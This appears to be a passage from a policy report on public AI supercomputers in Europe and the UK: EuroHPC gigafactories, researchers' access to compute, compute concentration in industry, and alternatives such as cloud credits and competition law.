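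All five start-ups named the cost of compute as an important constraint. Four wanted public machines mainly for training. None worked mainly on large language models; they were building narrow, specialised systems, for which a medium-sized machine is enough. Their conditions included a decision within two to four weeks, ownership of what they produced, and an easy move to a commercial cloud once the product sold. Six of the ten organisations said that data was a basic bottleneck, which more chips would not fix.

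The interviews show that some firms outside the language model business could use a factory, but not how many. That is enough to answer the broadest version of the criticism. The researchers chose sectors with strict rules on data, where the case for a public machine is strongest. Neither Polish factory was running, so the firms were describing what they expected to need. If these firms are typical, academics will face more competition for the same computing hours.

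### Gigafactories

In January 2026, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) expanded EuroHPC's role by allowing it to support AI gigafactories. These are sites big enough to train very large models and then run them for many users.

EuroHPC wants up to seven AI Gigafactories. Four would have at least 75,000 accelerators each and three at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). All seven together would have at least 600,000 accelerators, 25 times as many as JUPITER. EuroHPC estimates that one site would cost €4 billion to €5 billion and have a power supply of 100 to 250 megawatts.

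These sites are funded differently from the factories. Companies lead the consortia that build and run them, and they must raise the money first. The EU and national governments promise to buy computing time once a site opens, which helps the companies borrow and attract investors. The EU and governments therefore become large customers, with less control over the sites than over supercomputers they own.

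The plan assumes up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors (Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*). Most of the public money is uncertain. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece that draws on the tender documents, reports that the EU has committed €1 billion, which participating states must at least match. Another €4 billion of EU money depends on the post-2027 budget, which governments have yet to agree.

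The EU has repeatedly delayed selecting sites. In October 2025 it still planned to choose five by the end of that year. EuroHPC did not open the call until 30 July 2026, and it extended the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids (Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026)). The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because the report appeared three weeks before the original deadline and bidders on large contracts often submit late.

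On 5 November EuroHPC again extended the deadline for Lot 1, one of the call's two parts, to 4 February 2027. It wanted to give member states time to complete their budget procedures and commit money (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). Lot 2 closed on 3 December 2026. Nokia, Telia and three other firms planned a joint bid with sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026).

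EuroHPC had expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and the sites to open within 18 months. Lot 1 is open until February, so that timetable leaves little room for delay.

Academics will be able to use the AI gigafactories. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists researchers among the intended users, and the regulation makes access free for public-law bodies, which include many universities. But the regulation also says that a share of the EU's computing time should go "primarily" to start-ups and small companies, and free access is of limited use to a research group if other users get priority.

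The public share could still be large by academic standards. The EU's purchases at each site are capped at 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. If the EU buys up to that limit and the states match it, public money would equal 34% of the cost. On a 75,000-chip site, 34% of the capacity would be 25,500 chips, slightly more than JUPITER has. The public share would probably be smaller, since the operator's price must also cover power and staff. Researchers would also have to share it with companies and public authorities.

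### What the UK can use

The UK joined EuroHPC as a participating state in 2024, on terms that cover research grants. EuroHPC JU lists UK researchers as eligible to apply, through the science route, for the EU's share of time on its older supercomputers, which it dates to before 2020. That rule does not cover JUPITER or the new AI Factory machines, so the 2023 review panel's warning about JUPITER has largely held.

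The UK hosts one of the 13 antennas. An antenna is meant to secure remote time on a partner factory's AI supercomputer, so it could give British users a way around the restriction. How much it helps will depend on how many hours the partner shares and when its new machine opens.

UK access to the gigafactories is less clear. EuroHPC has said that users in all its participating states will be able to use them, which appears to include the UK. However, EU governments added safeguards on the participation of non-EU countries when they agreed the new regulation (UKTIN's *European Council adopts position on the updated regulation to create AI gigafactories*). The 18 countries that signed up to buy computing time jointly are all EU members, so the UK has no national share to allocate.

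## Can public supercomputers counter corporate concentration?

Some campaigners and people in the industry support public compute because it could narrow the gap between the largest technology companies and everyone else. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, discusses this argument. Whether the argument holds depends on which kind of concentration a government wants to reduce.

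Corporate concentration is most visible in who builds the strongest models. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI identified none from universities. Large companies also employ many leading researchers, which gives them influence over the questions the field studies. A handful of firms supply the chips and cloud services that everyone else uses.

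A public supercomputer can affect each of these differently. It might give academics more freedom to choose their research while most of its budget goes to the dominant chip supplier. Public compute can counter corporate power in general only if a shortage of compute holds academics back, public machines are big enough to relieve it, public ownership makes researchers independent, and stronger academic research weakens the companies.

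### Is compute what holds academics back?

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) described a "compute divide" between companies and some universities. Ahmed and Wahed analysed 171,394 papers from 57 prestigious computer science conferences, according to *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022). They used the unexpected adoption of GPUs for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, from 2012 to study how the rise of deep learning changed who does AI research. Large technology firms and elite universities gained ground, while hundreds of mid-tier and lower-tier universities lost it. Text analysis suggested that unequal access to compute was part of the reason.

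This is good evidence that deep learning changed who does AI research, but weaker evidence about compute in particular. Deep learning also made large datasets and skilled engineers more valuable, and elite universities tend to have more of those too.

Surveys measure the shortage more directly. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no cloud budget. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) cites a survey in which 66% of scientists rated their satisfaction with their computing at three out of five or less, and only 10% had state-of-the-art hardware. Both sources may be citing the same survey, so their figures may not be independent.

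Even a small public award can more than double the compute available to a typical researcher. The typical researcher's four GPUs supply about 8,800 GPU hours over three months, and AIRR's Gateway route adds 10,000 over the same period.

Academics lack more than compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that pay ranges from about $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for the most sought-after people in industry, a gap that a free supercomputer does not close. Davies and Vipra's interviewees also described a particular shortage of people who can network many chips together and optimise the software that runs on them.

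Allen and Taufer point out that researchers also need time to write proposals, prepare budgets and file reports to get resources, and that this is hardest for staff with heavy teaching loads and little administrative help. Researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users of shared national machines in the United States between 2014 and 2023, and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Free compute therefore removes an obstacle for groups that already have data, skills and support, but it could widen the gap between universities unless other groups get extra help.

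### Are the machines big enough?

Epoch AI estimates that the private share of global AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Over that period, private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year and public capacity 1.8-fold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), published shortly before Isambard-AI opened, attributes about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance to the United States and 15% to China, with the UK and Germany playing marginal roles.

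Analysts compare sites with different chips by converting their capacity into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would provide the same computing power. Isambard-AI and JUPITER are easy to convert because each of their chips contains one GPU of this type. The company figures in the table come from Epoch AI's data on the largest sites and its estimate for OpenAI. The world total comes from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

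| System | H100 equivalents | Compared with Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 1 |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 4 times |
| AIRR's target for 2030 | About 106,000 | About 20 times |
| Meta's Prometheus site, May 2026 | 760,000 | 140 times |
| OpenAI's total capacity | About 1.7 million | 310 times |
| World total, January 2026 | Over 15 million | Over 2,700 times |

Prometheus was the largest single site in May, and Epoch AI projected that three sites would have at least a million H100 equivalents by November. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, as the largest in November by electrical power available to its computers, at about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

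The gap is also likely to grow. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would increase twentyfold in about two and a half years, while the UK aims to achieve the same increase in five years.

An academic award can still be enough to train a useful model. Without sparsity, an H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common precision for training. Real programs run well below the peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% of the peak, one GPU hour provides about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The largest award in AIRR's open access call, 1.4 million GPU hours, therefore provides about 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

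Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word). A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 7 × 10²³ operations, and the award could cover that run more than twice. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same text would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than three of the largest awards would provide, or 34 days' use of all of Isambard-AI.

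A leading company can use far more compute than the largest AIRR award provides. If Meta used its whole Prometheus site, at its May 2026 size, for 100 days, it would have 1.8 billion H100 hours, 1,300 times that award. Companies often divide a site between several jobs, but a quarter of Prometheus would still provide over 300 times the award over the same period.

Public supercomputers cannot match corporate computing capacity, but much of science and independent scrutiny does not need that scale. For example, the AI Security Institute's data poisoning study, run jointly with Anthropic, used models of up to 13 billion parameters. In its compute roadmap, DSIT promised the institute dedicated access to compute.

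Researchers can also examine models much larger than any they could train, if the developer publishes the parameters. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte at 8 bits per parameter. A single eight-GPU node of Cambridge's Zenith has 2.3 terabytes of GPU memory, which is enough to run the model. Researchers still cannot do experiments that require training such a model from scratch.

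### Cheaper models and more expensive research

A given level of AI performance also gets cheaper quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the lowest cost of reaching set scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

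The falling cost of running AI models helps academics who use existing models, but it does not show that they can catch up in building them. Roodman and Bye measured the cost of running models, not of training them, and estimate that the price of compute itself has fallen only about a sixth as fast. Companies save money too, and can spend it on stronger models.

AI research has begun to consume large amounts of inference, because researchers have AI agents write code and run experiments for them. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or over $500,000 in a year of 220 working days. The heaviest users used up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

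List prices overstate what its researchers' AI use costs OpenAI, because the company runs its own models. A university has to pay list prices or run an openly available model on chips it can use for free. If a GPU hour is worth $2, a 10,000-hour Gateway award is worth $20,000, or about eight days of AI use by OpenAI's median researcher.

Falling prices will make today's agents affordable to more academics, but by then companies will be using better ones, and probably more of them. Public programmes that plan only for training will therefore miss a growing part of what researchers need. The UK has started to respond by planning a £750 million machine that will be partly for inference.

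### Does public ownership bring independence?

A university that runs its own supercomputer decides which jobs go first and what happens to the data, but it still has to buy the machine from a supplier. Nvidia's chips account for most of the cost of Isambard-AI, for example. Davies and Vipra warn that public purchases of AI hardware can send public money to companies that already dominate the market. Their interviewees added that a government weakens its bargaining position when it buys specifically for AI, because few firms can bid.

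The dependence extends to software. Code written for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, must be adapted before it can run on another maker's. Many governments also rely on hardware companies to train supercomputer users, who learn the supplier's tools and so have a reason to want the same supplier next time.

The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, published a collection of essays for EU policymakers. It asked whether focusing public investment narrowly on AI could lock governments into particular infrastructure, and whether Europe's dependence on a few dominant companies is reversible or structural. The Next Web (2026) described reliance on Nvidia and AMD as a persistent constraint on Europe's public and private computing projects.

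Avoiding the big American cloud companies may not prevent corporate concentration. *Chasing the AI cloud in Europe*, a study from Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation, describes how Nvidia could capture the market for alternatives to them. Nvidia backs European start-ups that need chips and works with asset managers so that new data centres adopt its designs.

Public buyers can reduce their reliance on Nvidia by using several suppliers, as the UK has with its Intel and AMD machines in Cambridge. This gives them alternatives when negotiating prices and gives researchers a reason to write portable code, but it also makes more work for users. Davies and Vipra suggest that public facilities set aside some capacity to test hardware from smaller firms, but they consider it nearly impossible for most countries to bring chip production home in the short to medium term.

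Supplier diversity does little to reduce political risk, because Nvidia, AMD and Intel are all American companies. US-led export controls have already made advanced chips scarce in China, and Davies and Vipra report that start-ups there suffer more than the large firms that can stockpile. A country facing such controls would be better off with a public machine than with a foreign cloud account. The machine would keep running after a foreign government blocked new sales, whereas a cloud provider could close the account at once. Public ownership therefore protects existing research for some years, but the country still depends on its suppliers for spare parts, software updates and eventually a replacement.

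### Would stronger academic research weaken the companies?

Universities publish most of their results, and companies can read them. Allen and Taufer observe that academics have often responded to limited resources by developing ideas that others later scale up. The organisations with the most chips are best placed to scale up those ideas, so a public machine that helps academics find better training methods may also help the largest companies.

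Open results can help challengers too. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI, then a far smaller organisation, built its GPT models on it and overtook Google in public attention with ChatGPT. Open research lowered the barrier to entry for OpenAI, but the company also needed a great deal of compute, much of which came from Microsoft.

Companies can also hire researchers away from universities. Davies and Vipra argue that a lack of compute drives people into industry. If they are right, a public supercomputer should persuade some of them to stay. But experience with large clusters may also make them more attractive to employers who pay far more. The pay gap gives academics a strong reason to leave, but it can't be used to estimate how many would stay if they had a better computer.

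Public supercomputers have a better chance of countering corporate influence over the research agenda. Academics with their own computing time can work on minority languages or look for flaws in commercial models, even if no company would fund the work. Yet they may still have to fit their projects to government priorities, as on AIRR. Such a programme shifts some influence over research from companies to ministers. To widen the range of questions academics can study, it would also need to reserve time for projects outside those priorities.

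### What should go with the machines

Davies and Vipra conclude that public compute cannot address market concentration on its own. They interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts in the UK, the EU, the United States, Canada and India, and held two roundtables, with support from the Mozilla Foundation. Their proposals therefore rest on expert judgement rather than a comparison of outcomes between programmes.

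Some proposals concern who runs the programme. Davies and Vipra want independent advisory bodies with members from universities, civil society and smaller firms, clear rules on conflicts of interest, and published criteria for funding. They also suggest a cooling-off period before officials can work for the companies affected. The 2023 UK review, whose chair was also a Google vice president, shows why such rules matter even when everyone discloses their interests.

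They also want users to give something back. A facility could require users to publish their findings and share the models they train, while leaving them free to sell products later. This would stop one company from keeping all the benefits of a public award, but the largest companies could still use what others publish. Davies and Vipra found that programmes rarely ask for a share of profits or equity.

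The Mozilla Foundation sets a broader test for "public AI", which it says should create open resources that anyone can use, focus on people whom the market serves badly, and prioritise public-interest uses that companies neglect. Free computing time is only a first step towards meeting this test. Davies and Vipra found that most public programmes mainly serve researchers rather than these wider uses.

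### Alternatives to buying supercomputers

Governments can give researchers credits or vouchers for commercial clouds instead. India subsidises approved users, who choose the chips or cloud service they need. Researchers can start without waiting for a new building, and the government does not have to guess which hardware will suit them. But the money goes to existing providers, and Davies and Vipra warn that the government gets less control over the infrastructure and may simply subsidise large companies.

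The US pilot of a National AI Research Resource combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million in contributions from companies. Allen and Taufer report that it supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Companies gave most of the resources, so this model expands access at low public cost but leaves the programme dependent on their continued goodwill.

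Frontier laboratories already offer some of the access to their models that Whittlestone and colleagues asked for after the 2023 review. *After the Award (2026)* examined 15 programmes that might give academics and non-profit researchers access to advanced AI or the compute for it. Ten met its criteria, and the laboratories ran six of those. Researchers who win a place on such a programme may still be unable to start, for instance because their university has not cleared the tool for their group or their data are too sensitive to use with it. Governments could legally require companies to give independent researchers access, which would make scrutiny less dependent on the companies' consent.

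Competition law deals most directly with concentration in chips and cloud services. Davies and Vipra suggest that regulators could require dominant firms to give fair access to technologies such as CUDA, and stop them from tying hardware, software and cloud services together. Regulators might also limit how far a cloud provider can compete with its own customers in AI development. The EU's Digital Markets Act and the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act are possible models, although AI infrastructure may need further rules. These measures could make it easier for new suppliers to enter the market and for public buyers to switch to them, but they would not meet university researchers' immediate need for computing time.
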